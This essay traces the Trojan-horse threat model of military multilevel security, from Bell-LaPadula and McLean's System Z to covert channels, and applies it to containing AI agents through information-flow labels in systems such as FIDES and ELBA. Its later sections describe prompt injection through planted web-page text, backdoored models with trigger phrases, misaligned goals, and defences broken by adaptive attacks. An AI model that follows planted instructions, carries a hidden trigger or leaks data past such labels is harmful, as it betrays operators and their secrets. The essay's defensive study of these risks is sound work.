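# The Trojan-horse threat model of multilevel security as a template for untrusted AI

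## Classified computing, Trojan horses and untrusted AI

Multilevel security (MLS) means handling data of several secrecy levels on one computer system whose users hold different clearances. The US Department of Defense took up the problem in the late 1960s and spent several billion dollars on research into it between about 1980 and 2005. Its engineers assumed that any program running with access to secrets might serve an enemy, no matter who started it or how useful it was, and they looked for rules that would protect the secrets even then. This assumption may also fit AI models, which companies and governments now give private files, program code and network access, although nobody can fully predict what a model will do. Judging whether it fits requires knowing where the assumption came from and what the engineers meant by some ordinary-looking words, especially "trusted".

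### Levels, clearances and compartments

In March 1940 President Roosevelt signed an executive order that let the US government mark documents Restricted, Confidential or Secret. President Truman later added Top Secret. The mark, or classification, reflects how much damage a leak would do. Originally, information was Secret if leaking it could lead to deaths, and Top Secret if it could lead to many. People receive a matching clearance after a background check. For Secret, investigators search the FBI's fingerprint files. For Top Secret, they also look into the past five to fifteen years of employment, hold an interview and often add a polygraph test. A person may read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as its classification. Information can therefore move to higher levels but not to lower ones, unless someone with the authority declassifies it.

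A clearance gives access to only some of the material at its level. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) gives the example of Janet, who has a Secret clearance and works on a cryptographic device. She may read Secret papers about that device but not about spy satellites, because she has no "need to know" about the satellites. For the most sensitive material, agencies formalize this restriction with labels called compartments, and a reader must have access to every compartment marked on a document. Walker's 1980 Department of Defense paper, *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, describes a user with a Secret clearance in compartment B, who may read anything up to Secret in B but nothing in A or C.

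A reader with level L₁ and set of compartments C₁ may read a document with level L₂ and compartments C₂ when L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ contains all of C₂. This rule leaves some pairs of labels unordered. For example, if one label is Top Secret without compartment B and the other is Secret with B, a reader with either label cannot read a document with the other.

As MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) point out in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, the paper system relied on readers not to copy what they had read into a less secret document. No lock enforced this. The system depended on background checks, which can be done only on people.

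### What time-sharing changed

Early computers fitted this system well enough. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that trained staff ran jobs from punched cards, one after another, on machines in guarded rooms, and that people commonly believed locks and background checks were enough protection. According to Multicians, a site on the history of the Multics operating system, the military at first gave each secret application its own computer or cleared the machine completely between jobs. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, calls the guarded arrangement dedicated mode. Everyone inside the fence is allowed to see everything on the machine, so no fault in the computer, even deliberate sabotage, can expose a secret to the wrong person.

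From the early 1960s, time-sharing upset this by letting one computer serve many people at once, switching rapidly among their programs. Different users' programs and data now sat in main memory together, and the users typed at terminals out of sight of the operators and each other. Anderson (1972) wrote in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, a report for the US Air Force, that safe handling of classified data had depended on separating users by serving them one at a time, and that time-sharing replaced controls a guard could see with "logical and intangible program controls".

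Keeping separate machines for different levels of classification was possible, but it was miserable for users and expensive. Paul Karger, who worked for the Air Force in those years, described logging off a Confidential system, walking across a yard to another hut, showing a pass to an armed guard and logging on to a Secret system, over a dozen times a day. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that Anderson's panel put the cost to the Air Force at $100 million a year. Two Air Force commands told the panel that less than one per cent of the data in their planned systems was classified, yet each system had to be designed around that data. An organisation might have to build a vault and install cipher equipment around a terminal that handled only unclassified work.

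The commands wanted multilevel mode, in which the computer itself distinguishes the classification levels and controls each user's access. This mode puts an attacker in a much stronger position. In dedicated mode he has to get past the guards, but in multilevel mode he may be a legitimate user with a low clearance or none, and he needs only a flaw in the software.

### The hostile program

Designers of operating systems in this period kept programs apart to guard against accidents. At a computer conference in the spring of 1967, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the government, warned that shared machines could pass one user's information to another. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) went further, saying that programs "must be considered to be hostile". MacKenzie and Pottinger, who reconstruct the session, report that Peters applied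 this to memory protection. Several products on the market stopped a program from writing outside its own area of memory but not from reading there. This was adequate against bugs, since a stray read rarely harms anyone, but useless against a spy trying to read other users' data.

In the same year, a defence contractor proposed to sell commercial customers time on a mainframe it was using for a classified aircraft project. The Department of Defense found that it had no policy for such a case and set up a task force under Ware. In its report of February 1970, the task force extended the reading rule for paper to users, terminals, files and jobs, and conceded that operating systems were too large and complex to test exhaustively. The government classified the report Confidential, which by Schaefer's account kept it from circulating widely. Roger Schell, then an Air Force major, thought it set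 out the problems but offered almost no solutions.

The Pentagon soon found that its World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS) was vulnerable to programs that did something useful while secretly doing something else. It responded by restricting the system to people with Top Secret clearances, which protected the secrets but shut out many of the people the system was meant to serve. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the first volume of the Air Force report, judged that no local patches could make up for the lack of security principles in the WWMCCS operating system. Schell describes an unnamed "major command and control system" whose advocates promised security because the contract required it. A team of official attackers found flaws so deep that the evaluators declared the machine "not only insecure but insecurable".

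Schell had by then commissioned the study that gave the threat its lasting definition. James Anderson, a computer consultant, wrote it in 1972 for a panel of specialists from universities, industry and government. The panel distinguished outsiders, whom fences and ciphers stopped fairly well, from what it called the malicious user, who already has legitimate access and attacks through programming. Some people dismissed the idea of an enemy agent inside an organisation as paranoid, but the panel replied that this possibility kept security officers from allowing multilevel computing. It refused to argue about motives, since a foreign agent and a disgruntled clerk call for the same defence.

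The second volume contains an early description of the Trojan horse, which Anderson credits to the panel member Daniel Edwards of the NSA. A Trojan horse is a program that does its advertised job while secretly doing something its user does not want. Anderson's ideal example is a text editor. People have to give an editor access to the files they edit, so an editor supplied by an enemy can copy those files to a place where the enemy will later look. The attacker does not have to break into the files, because the victim runs the program willingly.

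Schell's team built a Trojan horse. One computer installation had programs that kept classified and unclassified jobs apart, and advocates in the Air Staff were recommending it as a solution to the multilevel problem. Working from an unclassified job, the team got into the operating system and altered those programs so that they hid a copy of each classified job, which a later unclassified job collected. This proves that the attack was feasible, but it is little evidence of how often enemies tried it. Schell was arguing for the revival of a research programme that the Air Force had just ended, and he concedes that counterintelligence had no hard evidence of exploitation. He argues, however, that a lack of known break-ins demonstrates nothing about security, and he cites the German Enigma cipher, which its users thought safe throughout the war because nobody had shown them that the British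 were reading it.

The Trojan horse also requires a distinction between users and subjects that was unnecessary for paper documents. A user is a person, and a subject is a running program that acts for a user, which MacKenzie and Pottinger call a "surrogate". The early papers used these terms loosely, and both Anderson and Walker count people as subjects too. The distinction matters because a clearance is based on an investigation of a person, but on an ordinary system every program that person starts inherits the same access without any investigation. A loyal officer can therefore run a text editor that contains a Trojan horse. For certain military systems, the Air Force had dealt with this danger by having programmers with clearances write all the software in closed facilities. It could no longer do this once it bought its operating systems from commercial manufacturers and its users began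 to write and borrow programs.

### The reference monitor and the meaning of "trusted"

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can do and what must be protected. Anderson's panel insisted on settling it before any design. The panel's own model was roughly that the attacker may have written any program on the system outside a small protected core, and that this program runs with the access of whoever starts it, but the system must still keep classified data from people without clearance for it. The panel left other dangers to other measures and assumed reliable identification of users, physical protection of the machines and terminals, secure communication lines and working hardware.

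For the core, Schell had proposed what the report calls a reference monitor, which stands between subjects and objects (the files, devices, memory areas and programs that a subject may want to use). One can picture the permissions as a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object, each cell listing what that subject may do there, such as read or write. The monitor checks every attempted access against the table. Anderson sets three requirements for a mechanism that implements it:

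- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure.

Anderson shows what these demand by applying them to GCOS III, a commercial operating system from the General Electric and Honeywell line. Its hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own memory. But programs called on the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that check switched off, so not every access went through the monitor. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would also fail, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and penetration teams had already tampered with it. By contrast, a demonstration kernel (the software part of a reference monitor) that the MITRE Corporation later built for the Air Force had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions.

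With such a kernel in place, the rest of the software no longer needs to be trusted. Schell, Downey and Popek (1973), in *Preliminary Notes on the Design of Secure Military Computer Systems*, write that an antagonist could have "complete freedom" in the remainder of the system without compromising the protection. This holds only as far as the kernel's rules are the right ones. A rule against reading above one's level doesn't stop a Trojan horse from copying what its user may read to a lower level, so David Bell and Leonard LaPadula soon added a rule against writing to a lower level, the star property. The system also still depends on trusted people. Anderson's plan called for programmers with full clearances to write the security functions in a secure environment, because a saboteur among them could defeat the protection. But with a kernel, far fewer people and far less code can do that kind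 of damage.

Engineers came to use the term "trusted computing base" for the parts of a system whose failure could break its security policy. A part is "trusted" in this sense because of the harm its failure could do, whether or not it deserves trust, and somebody has to verify each trusted part. Walker gives the example of device drivers, the programs that run disks and terminals. On the PDP-11, a popular minicomputer, input and output had direct access to memory, so every driver had to be trusted. A Honeywell machine had extra protection hardware that checked those accesses like any others, which limited the damage a driver could do and let drivers stay untrusted, whatever the quality of their code.

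Usage was never quite consistent. Walker also uses "trusted operating system" as praise, for a system with enough safeguards to process several levels at once. The narrower sense explains an otherwise odd statement in the Orange Book, the Department of Defense's evaluation criteria of the 1980s, whose abstract is reproduced in UC Davis' *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*. The Orange Book says, as a recommendation, that most components of the strongest products can be "completely untrusted".

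### The AI model as unknown software

An AI model is a neural network that learns its behaviour from large amounts of data. Its developers do not write that behaviour line by line, and no one can yet determine all of it by inspecting the finished network. An AI agent is a program that connects a model to tools so that it can open files, run commands and send messages over many steps with little supervision. In the terms of multilevel security, the person who sets the task is the user and the agent is a subject. The agent acts with access that someone has delegated to it, and no clearance process exists for it.

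A model can come to act against its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, in three ways. One is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the AI reads to make it follow their instructions. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, so it may mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction. Cryptosmith describes a forerunner in the word-processor macro, a small program inside a document that runs with the reader's permissions when the reader opens the file. Macros ran through a separate feature that users could switch off, whereas an agent can't do its work without reading.

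An attacker can also secretly add examples to the training data, or alter the network after training, to produce a model that behaves well until a chosen phrase appears. Anderson's second volume describes a similar hidden entry point in an operating system, which opens only when a caller supplies a particular, arbitrarily chosen number, so that nobody discovers it by accident.

The remaining way needs no attacker. Training rewards behaviour that developers can measure, and a model may learn goals that earn the reward but differ from the ones the developers intended. A model is misaligned if its goals, and so its actions, differ from what its developers or users intended. The 1972 panel did not face this case, since the hostility in a Trojan horse came from its author.

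Should operators treat a model as military security treated unknown software, assuming that it is hostile and relying only on rules that hold if it is? The appeal is the same one the panel saw in ignoring motives. A rule that contains the worst program a spy could write also contains a model misled by a planted email or one with goals of its own, so operators don't have to determine which they have. Skeptics can point out that a Trojan horse stole secrets for someone outside, whereas a misaligned model may have no accomplice and may do its harm through bad work. They may also prefer to compare the model to a human insider, an employee who passed a background check but could still turn. And a text editor needs only the file being edited, while an agent is useful largely because it reads widely and acts on what it finds. The hardest part of the question is how useful an agent would remain under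 rules designed to contain a hostile text editor.

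## How mandatory rules stop a Trojan horse that owner-set permissions let through

On most shared computers, the person who creates a file decides who else may use it. Under this scheme, called discretionary access control, the owner or a program acting for the owner can change the file's permissions. Under mandatory access control, the system sets rules that neither users nor their programs can change. Owner-set permissions work well enough when users are loyal and their programs do only what the users want, but a Trojan horse defeats these permissions. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) demonstrates this with three users, Tom, Dick and Harry, then tries the same attack against the two mandatory rules of the Bell-LaPadula model.

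### The example with owner-set permissions

Tom has a confidential file called PRIVATE that he wants Dick, but not Harry, to be able to read. The system records permissions in a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object, like the one a reference monitor checks. Because Tom owns PRIVATE, he controls its column. He enters "read" in Dick's cell and leaves Harry's empty. Dick cannot pass his permission on to anyone else.

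A disloyal Dick could easily get around this by copying the contents into a new file, COPY-OF-PRIVATE, and, as its owner, letting Harry read it. As long as Dick kept the copy reasonably up to date, Harry wouldn't need to open PRIVATE. Tom can guard against this by choosing his friends carefully, as people do with paper documents.

Choosing carefully does not help if Dick is loyal but uses a text editor that Harry wrote. The editor does everything Dick wants from an editor, and Harry has added some hidden instructions. The attack goes like this:

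1. Dick starts the editor. The system runs it as a subject acting for Dick, with all of Dick's permissions.
2. The editor opens PRIVATE. Dick may read the file, so the system lets the editor read it.
3. The editor creates COPY-OF-PRIVATE and writes the contents of PRIVATE into it. Dick may create files, and he owns the ones his programs create.
4. The editor enters "read" in Harry's cell for the new file. An owner may do this, and the editor acts for the owner.
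5. Harry opens COPY-OF-PRIVATE.

The table now looks like this:

| | PRIVATE | COPY-OF-PRIVATE |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | own, read, write | |
| Dick | read | own, read, write |
| Harry | | read |

Tom's column is exactly as he left it, and the system enforced every cell correctly. The attack still succeeded because the system cannot distinguish what Dick wants from what a program running in his name does. It also succeeded because the permissions apply to the file, not to the information in it, so nothing restricts copying. If Tom ran the editor himself, Harry would not need a copy, because the editor could enter "read" in Harry's cell for PRIVATE.

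Tom could ask the administrators to allow only software without Trojan horses. Sandhu considers this hardly practical, particularly where people need high assurance. Taking away Dick's freedom to share his own files would prevent step 4, but then the control would no longer be discretionary.

### Predicting who will gain a right

An administrator might still hope to work out in advance from the permission table whether Harry could ever gain access to something he shouldn't have. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this question, which they called the "safety" problem, in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). The problem is to decide whether a certain subject can ever acquire a certain right to a certain object, starting from a given configuration of the system. Their model consists of a permission table and a fixed set of commands for changing it. For example, one command might check that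 a subject owns a file and then enter "read" in another subject's cell.

They proved that the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. The proof treats the table as a computer's memory. If commands can create new subjects and objects, the table can grow without limit, and suitable commands can carry out any computation on it. One can then design a system that leaks a right exactly when a chosen computation finishes. No algorithm can determine for every computation whether it finishes, so none can determine for every such system whether the right will leak.

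The result does not rule out analysing a particular system, and Harrison and colleagues showed that restricted versions of the problem are decidable, including the version for systems whose commands each make a single change to the table. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found a faulty assumption in the original proof about how hard that version is and corrected the proof, but the general undecidability result still stands.

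Even a perfect answer to the safety problem would not have protected Tom. An analyst who asked whether Harry could ever acquire a right to PRIVATE would correctly answer no, yet Harry read its contents in another file. Discretionary control therefore has two separate weaknesses. Nobody can predict in general how rights will spread, and a secret can reach someone who never acquires a right to the file that held it.

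### Labels and how to combine them

Mandatory control starts by giving every subject and object x a label λ(x), made up of a secrecy level and a set of compartments. One label dominates another, written λ(x) ≥ λ(y), if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments. This is the same test used for reading paper documents.

The system also needs a label for information that comes from more than one source. Sandhu uses a personnel database in which compartment A stands for salaries and B for medical records. If a program combines the two, the result needs the label {A, B}, so that only someone entitled to see both can read it. This combined label is the join of the original two. To compute a join, the system takes the higher of the two levels and all the compartments from both:

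Top Secret {A} ⊕ Secret {B} = Top Secret {A, B}

The join dominates both original labels, and any other label that dominates both also dominates the join. It is therefore the lowest label that protects everything in the mixture, and a higher one would shut out readers unnecessarily.

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning worked out when a set of labels has this structure, called a lattice. The set must be finite and partially ordered by dominance, with a lowest label for public information and a join for every pair of labels. A partial order allows some pairs to be unordered, like Top Secret {A} and Secret {B}. It is also transitive, so if X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z.

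Lattices can be very large because each new compartment doubles the number of possible labels. Sandhu reports an example, based on common military practice, with four levels and eight compartments. It uses 21 of the 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 possible labels. In systems holding the most sensitive information, sometimes nobody has a clearance equal to the highest label.

According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the System Development Corporation used a similar idea in Adept-50, an operating system it built in the late 1960s. Adept-50 classified the files a job created according to the job's "high-water mark", the highest classification the job had reached. Ware's task force noticed that a calculated result, such as a weapon's range, may be more sensitive than any of the data used to calculate it. The join protects the result only as well as the most sensitive inputs, so in such a case a person has to decide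 on a higher label.

### The two rules

A user's clearance sets the highest label that their subjects may have. A user with a Top Secret clearance can log in at Secret, and the programs they start then run as Secret subjects. The same text editor can run for the same person at Secret in the morning and at Unclassified in the afternoon, with different access each time. For now, we assume that a subject keeps its label while it runs.

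The Bell-LaPadula model has two mandatory rules:

- **The simple security property:** a subject s may read an object o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
- **The star property:** a subject s may write to an object o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

The first rule forbids reading up, and the second forbids writing down. "Write" here means adding or changing information without seeing what is already there. To both read and write a file, a program must satisfy both rules, so the file and the program must have the same label.

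The rules are necessary conditions for access, so the owner's permissions still apply. The system allows access only when the table and the labels both permit it. Tom can therefore keep a Secret file from another Secret user, but he can't give an Unclassified user access to it.

Reading moves information from an object to a subject, and writing moves it from a subject to an object. If a subject s reads o₁ and writes o₂, the rules together require

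λ(o₁) ≤ λ(s) ≤ λ(o₂).

Information can therefore move only to a label that dominates the one it came from. Because dominance is transitive, a chain of programs cannot get around this restriction. If one program copies a file and a second program copies the copy, the second copy still has a label at least as high as the original's.

The star property applies to programs, not to people. A person with a Secret clearance may write an unclassified memo, because the investigators who cleared them trust them to leave the secrets out. But they must log in at Unclassified to write it, so that none of the programs they use can read anything Secret.

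### The example with mandatory rules

Now suppose Tom and Dick have Secret clearances and Harry has none. Tom creates PRIVATE while logged in at Secret, so the file is Secret. Because all of Harry's subjects run at Unclassified, the simple security property stops them from reading PRIVATE. Dick again uses Harry's editor.

If Dick runs the editor at Secret, it can read PRIVATE. It can also create COPY-OF-PRIVATE, but the star property requires the new file to be Secret or higher. The editor may then enter "read" in Harry's cell, as before, but this has no effect because Harry's Unclassified subjects can't read a Secret file.

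If Dick runs the editor at Unclassified, it can create an Unclassified file and give Harry access to it. But the editor can't read PRIVATE, so it can't copy anything from PRIVATE into the file.

The attack requires one subject to read at Secret and write at Unclassified, and no label permits both. It also fails if Tom runs the editor. The editor can enter "read" in Harry's cell for PRIVATE, but the labels still keep Harry out. However Harry rewrites the editor, the attack fails as long as the editor can move information only by reading and writing objects.

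A program could pass information from anything it reads to anything it writes. Sandhu argues that without knowing what the program does, one must assume that every flow it could cause occurs. The mandatory rules therefore prevent the program from causing a forbidden flow. The system applies them using only the labels of the subject and the object and the kind of access, without inspecting the program's code, checking who wrote it or watching for suspicious behaviour.

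This makes the rules very robust, but they also restrict honest programs, because the system treats an honest program the same as a Trojan horse with the same label. If Dick edits PRIVATE with an honest editor running at Secret, the editor cannot save his shopping list in an Unclassified file, even though the list contains no secrets.

The mandatory rules do not stop the attack if Harry also has a Secret clearance. The editor creates a Secret copy, enters "read" in Harry's cell, and Harry reads it. Because the rules only separate different labels, only the owner-set permissions restrict access among people who share a label. An administrator could protect PRIVATE by putting it in a compartment that Dick has and Harry lacks, but doing this for every private arrangement between colleagues would require a great many compartments.

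Oddly, the rules also let an Unclassified program write to a Secret file. The program can't learn anything this way, but it could damage or destroy the file. Some systems therefore let programs write only at their own level, and Biba's integrity rules deal with such damage more generally. A Secret program could still signal to an Unclassified one through a covert channel, for instance by taking up a lot of memory and then releasing it.

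### Why Bell and LaPadula added the star property

The original reports that Bell and LaPadula wrote at MITRE for the Air Force show that the star property developed more gradually than histories usually suggest. Those histories present it as an answer to the Trojan horse. MacKenzie and Pottinger write that Bell and LaPadula realised they could defeat Trojan horses by ensuring that subjects could not write down.

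The first volume of Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1 March 1973) gave only the condition on reading. A system state was secure if every subject had a high enough clearance, and all the necessary compartments, for every object it was accessing. Near the end, they noticed a problem with "append" access, which lets a subject add material to an object. If the material is more secret than the object's classification, someone with a low clearance might later read it. They wrote that the system must prevent this, but did not yet give a general rule for doing so.

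The rule appeared in the second volume, dated 31 May 1973. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates the original version in modern notation. If a subject can observe one object and alter another at the same time, the altered object's classification must dominate the observed one's. The rule compares the two objects' classifications, regardless of the subject's own level.

The third volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell (1974), gave each subject a current security level, so the system could check a program's request to open a file with a single comparison. In the earlier version, the system had to compare the file with every file the program already had open. The volume also let designers exempt subjects they had shown would never mix information of different levels. This exemption was the origin of the trusted subject.

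Bell also explains that the rule was meant to stop a subject with access to two objects at different levels from putting information from the higher one into the lower one. The lower object's label could then be wrong, and the system would have lost control of the situation. Bell doesn't mention an enemy in this explanation, and describes the benefit as preventing untrusted subjects from degrading the system "by mistake (an unexpected side-effect of a program or a bug)".

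The *Unified Exposition*, which Bell and LaPadula wrote in 1975 and the Air Force issued in March 1976, introduces the threat of a malicious program. In a passage that Rushby quotes, they describe a Trojan horse without using the term. They explain that because the model protects containers of information rather than the information itself, "a malicious program" might put classified information into a container with a lower label.

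The authors may well have had hostile programs in mind earlier, since the same Air Force division had commissioned Anderson's report, which described the Trojan horse in 1972. But the third volume justified the rule as a precaution against mixing, whatever the cause. The rule applies regardless of why a program would copy a secret to a lower level, so it stops a spy's program and a faulty one equally well. The authors therefore did not need to change it when they named the malicious program as a reason.

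### The Basic Security Theorem

By 1981 the model had considerable influence. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* reports that nearly all projects to design or build secure systems for classified information had used a formal mathematical model of security. Many people drew particular confidence from a result called the Basic Security Theorem.

The theorem treats a computer as a sequence of states. A state records which subjects are accessing which objects, the permission table and all the labels. It is secure if every access in it obeys the simple security property, the star property and the permission table. The theorem says that a system is secure if and only if it starts in a secure state and every change of state meets two conditions:

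- It adds no access that would break the rules in the new state.
- It removes any existing access that would break them in the new state.

The proof is by induction. The initial state is secure, and each step from a secure state leads to another secure state, so the system never reaches an insecure one. In the simpler version from March 1973, Bell and LaPadula pointed out that their proof did not depend on the permission table or on the rules for changing it. The undecidability result therefore does not affect the mandatory rules. No entry in the table can override the labels, so nobody has to predict how the table will change.

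The theorem makes security much easier to maintain, because the system has to check only each new state, not the whole history. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, Schell told an Air Force audience in 1979 that a kernel precisely following such a model was "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never thought of.

Rushby considers the theorem close to empty, because the same induction works for any property, good or bad, that can be checked in each state. McLean had shown this before System Z. He reversed the star property, so that subjects could move information only from higher levels to lower ones, and proved an essentially identical theorem for this absurd system. The theorem therefore shows that a property always holds if every step preserves it, but it provides no evidence that the property amounts to security.

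### System Z and changing labels

*Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) illustrated this criticism with a hypothetical computer called System Z. It starts in a secure state and has one kind of action. Whenever a subject requests any access to any object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in the table and grants the access.

After this, all labels are equal, so nobody is reading up or writing down, and the permission table also allows the access. Every state of System Z is therefore secure by the model's definition, even though anyone can read anything. Harry can read PRIVATE by asking for it, without a Trojan horse. The Orange Book had stated that the star property was enough to stop Trojan horse attacks from compromising information, and McLean argued that System Z proves this false.

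McLean concluded that a definition of security must restrict the changes between states as well as the states themselves. He proposed a definition under which an action may grant an access or change a label but cannot do both at once, which rules out System Z. But he admitted that his version was still too relaxed. It allowed a system to lower an object's label when nobody was using the object, after which someone with a low clearance could open it, so a modified System Z could do its damage in two steps.

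Some defenders replied that the model implicitly included tranquility, the condition that labels do not change. That condition makes System Z impossible. McLean rejected this defence because the 1976 report does not mention tranquility and contains a rule for changing an object's label. He thought the rule was reasonable, since a system whose labels could never change would be too confining to use.

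Bell, in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security*, answered the following year. Bell distinguished the model's defined security from people's intuitive idea of security. The model covered three aspects of the intuitive idea and had never claimed to cover them all. If designers didn't want a transition like System Z's, they could add a condition to exclude it, and Bell pointed to the tranquility condition in the first volume. Bell also separated two versions of it:

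- **Strong tranquility:** object labels never change after the initial state.
- **Weak tranquility:** an object's label changes only when a subject with authority to change it explicitly asks.

Both men have a point about the history, because they are discussing different reports. The first theorem of March 1973 required all labels to stay fixed. But a few pages later, Bell and LaPadula proved a revised theorem that let the system raise clearances and lower classifications "without security compromise". Lowering every classification at once would have satisfied that theorem too, so the gap that System Z exposed was there from the beginning.

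Bell also argued that a designer might want System Z's mass downgrading. For example, soldiers observing the enemy from forward positions might carry a computer that, if they are about to be captured, overwrites every file and then marks the empty files Unclassified. According to Bell, numerous systems in approved use had such a function. The model does not represent the overwriting, so in the model this function looks the same as System Z's downgrading.

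The example shows that downgrading everything can be harmless, but it also supports McLean's practical complaint. The soldiers' computer is safe only because it erased the files, and an evaluator who checked only the model's definition would also approve a computer that hadn't erased them. Bell answered that someone must compare the model carefully with the real system and ask the designers whether they meant to include such a transition. That advice is sensible, but it leaves much of the work to the person doing the comparison, and the theorem doesn't help with it.

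Bell compared the dispute to three definitions of the greatest common divisor. For 4 and 6, the loosest definition admits 0, 2 and −2, while the strictest admits only 2. Bell argued that the definitions are merely different, so none can be used to show that another is inadequate. But someone simplifying the fraction 4/6 would have a good reason to reject the loosest definition, because it admits 0 and dividing by 0 is undefined.

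Whether a Trojan horse can leak data depends on who can change labels. Under the 1976 rule for changing an object's label, an untrusted subject may not lower it. Rushby notes that the model's definition of security does not require this condition, although any real security does. Without it, Harry's editor could read PRIVATE at Secret, make a Secret copy, close the copy and relabel it Unclassified.

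Raising labels can leak information too. Suppose a Secret program may raise Unclassified files to Secret. When it raises one, Unclassified programs can notice that they no longer see the file. With eight such files, a Trojan horse in the Secret program can send eight bits by choosing which to raise.

A program can also leak a secret by changing its own level, even if every state along the way obeys both rules. Rushby describes a Trojan horse that reads a secret at a high level and encodes it by choosing which of several low files to open for reading. It then closes the secret file, lowers its own level to match the low files, and recovers the secret by checking which of them it has open. It can now write the secret to a low file.

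Strong tranquility would keep the labels of files fixed, so programs could not leak secrets by raising or lowering them. A Trojan horse could still leak secrets by changing its own level, so the system would have to keep the levels of subjects fixed as well. But people sometimes need to reclassify files, and Sandhu describes a safe way to raise a label. A user with a Secret clearance who wants to make an Unclassified file Secret should log in at Unclassified and make the change from there. The program making the change may be a Trojan horse, but it has had no access to anything Secret, so its choice of files cannot reveal a secret.

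## The same rules applied to AI agents

The two Bell-LaPadula rules forbid a program to read above its level or write below it. They are simplest to apply when the program keeps one label while it runs. A fixed label suits an AI agent badly, because nobody knows at the start which files and web pages the agent will need. Designers of agent security have mostly turned to an older method that changes a program's label according to what it reads.

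### The high-water mark and the context window

The older arrangement is the high-water mark of Adept-50, a time-sharing system from the late 1960s. *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (Weissman, 1969) presented the system before the Department of Defense had approved it for classified data. When a subject s reads an object o, the system replaces the subject's label λ(s) with the join λ(s) ⊕ λ(o). A program can therefore write to Low files only until it first reads something High, because its own label then becomes High.

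A language model behaves much like such a job. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time. The program around the model sends it the conversation so far, and the model replies with a request (a tool call), such as to open a file. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The model computes each reply from the whole window, and nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced it. As with Sandhu's unknown programs, one has to assume that all of them did. Each reply must therefore carry the join of the labels of everything in the window, and this label cannot fall until someone starts a new conversation.

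*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, perhaps the closest modern counterpart. The model acts by writing small Haskell programs, and each program has a "current label" that changes with every read. ELBA checks this label when the program tries to write.

Most of these systems also track integrity, meaning how far one can rely on where data came from. Data is Trusted if it comes from a source the operator relies on, such as the user's own request, and Untrusted if an outsider could have written it, as with a web page. Anything derived even partly from Untrusted data is Untrusted. This follows Biba's rules, which mirror Bell-LaPadula, and it is aimed at prompt injection. ("Trusted" here describes data, unlike the "trusted" in "trusted computing base".)

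### A worked example

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to read a secret design file, look at a supplier's web page and email the supplier a question about delivery times. The supplier is allowed to read only Low data.

| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the context window |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The engineer makes the request | Trusted, Low | Trusted, Low |
| 2. The agent reads the design file | Trusted, High | Trusted, High |
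| 3. The agent reads the supplier's page | Untrusted, Low | Untrusted, High |
| 4. The agent tries to email the supplier | | The system refuses |

The system can apply two tests at step 4. Under the secrecy test, everyone who receives the email must be allowed to read data with the window's label, but the supplier isn't allowed to. Under the integrity test, an action with real consequences must come from a Trusted window. This window is Untrusted, because the page might contain planted instructions to attach the design file. The email fails both tests, even if it contains only the harmless question about delivery times.

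The page fetch in step 3 could leak data, because a program could put part of the design file in the address that the agent sends to the server. A strict secrecy test would refuse the fetch, since the window is already High. The agent could avoid the refusal by fetching the page before it opens the file. Designers can also relax the test to let data out whenever the window is Trusted, on the assumption that the user wanted this. Researchers call this relaxation robust declassification. It allows the fetch at step 3 but still blocks the email at step 4.

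### How FIDES keeps the label down

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that enforces such tests. FIDES attaches labels to data as tools read it. A confidentiality label can be High or Low, or it can list the people allowed to read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. Each field of a tool's result can have its own label, so the time an email arrived can be Trusted while the body is Untrusted.

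Before each tool call, ordinary program code compares the labels of the call and its arguments with a policy. The model takes no part in this decision, so no wording on a web page can change the outcome. Defences that try to recognise malicious text, or train the model to ignore it, have a poor record by comparison. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers broke twelve published defences of this kind, most of them more than 90% of the time, using attacks designed with each defence in mind.

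Costa and colleagues propose the two tests from the example as policies, and an operator can require either or both. The secrecy test alone limits what a successful prompt injection can achieve, but it does not prevent injection.

With these checks alone, an agent can soon do little, because a single web page makes the window Untrusted for the rest of the conversation. To avoid this, when a tool result would raise the window's label, FIDES stores the result in a variable outside the window and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use the name in a later tool call, and FIDES then inserts the contents together with their label.

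In the engineer's case, the design file and the supplier's page would each go into a variable, so the window would stay Trusted and Low. The agent could then write the question about delivery times using only the engineer's request, and sending it would pass both tests.

If the engineer also wants the file compared with the page, the agent can pass both variables to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this arrangement, called the dual-LLM pattern, in 2023. The comparison goes into a third variable, which is Untrusted and High. The agent can send it, without reading it, to a colleague who is permitted to see the design file, because the choice of recipient is Trusted and a policy can allow the body of a message to be Untrusted. The agent can't send the comparison to the supplier. Planted text on the page could still spoil the comparison,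 for instance with an instruction to the quarantined model to leave it empty.

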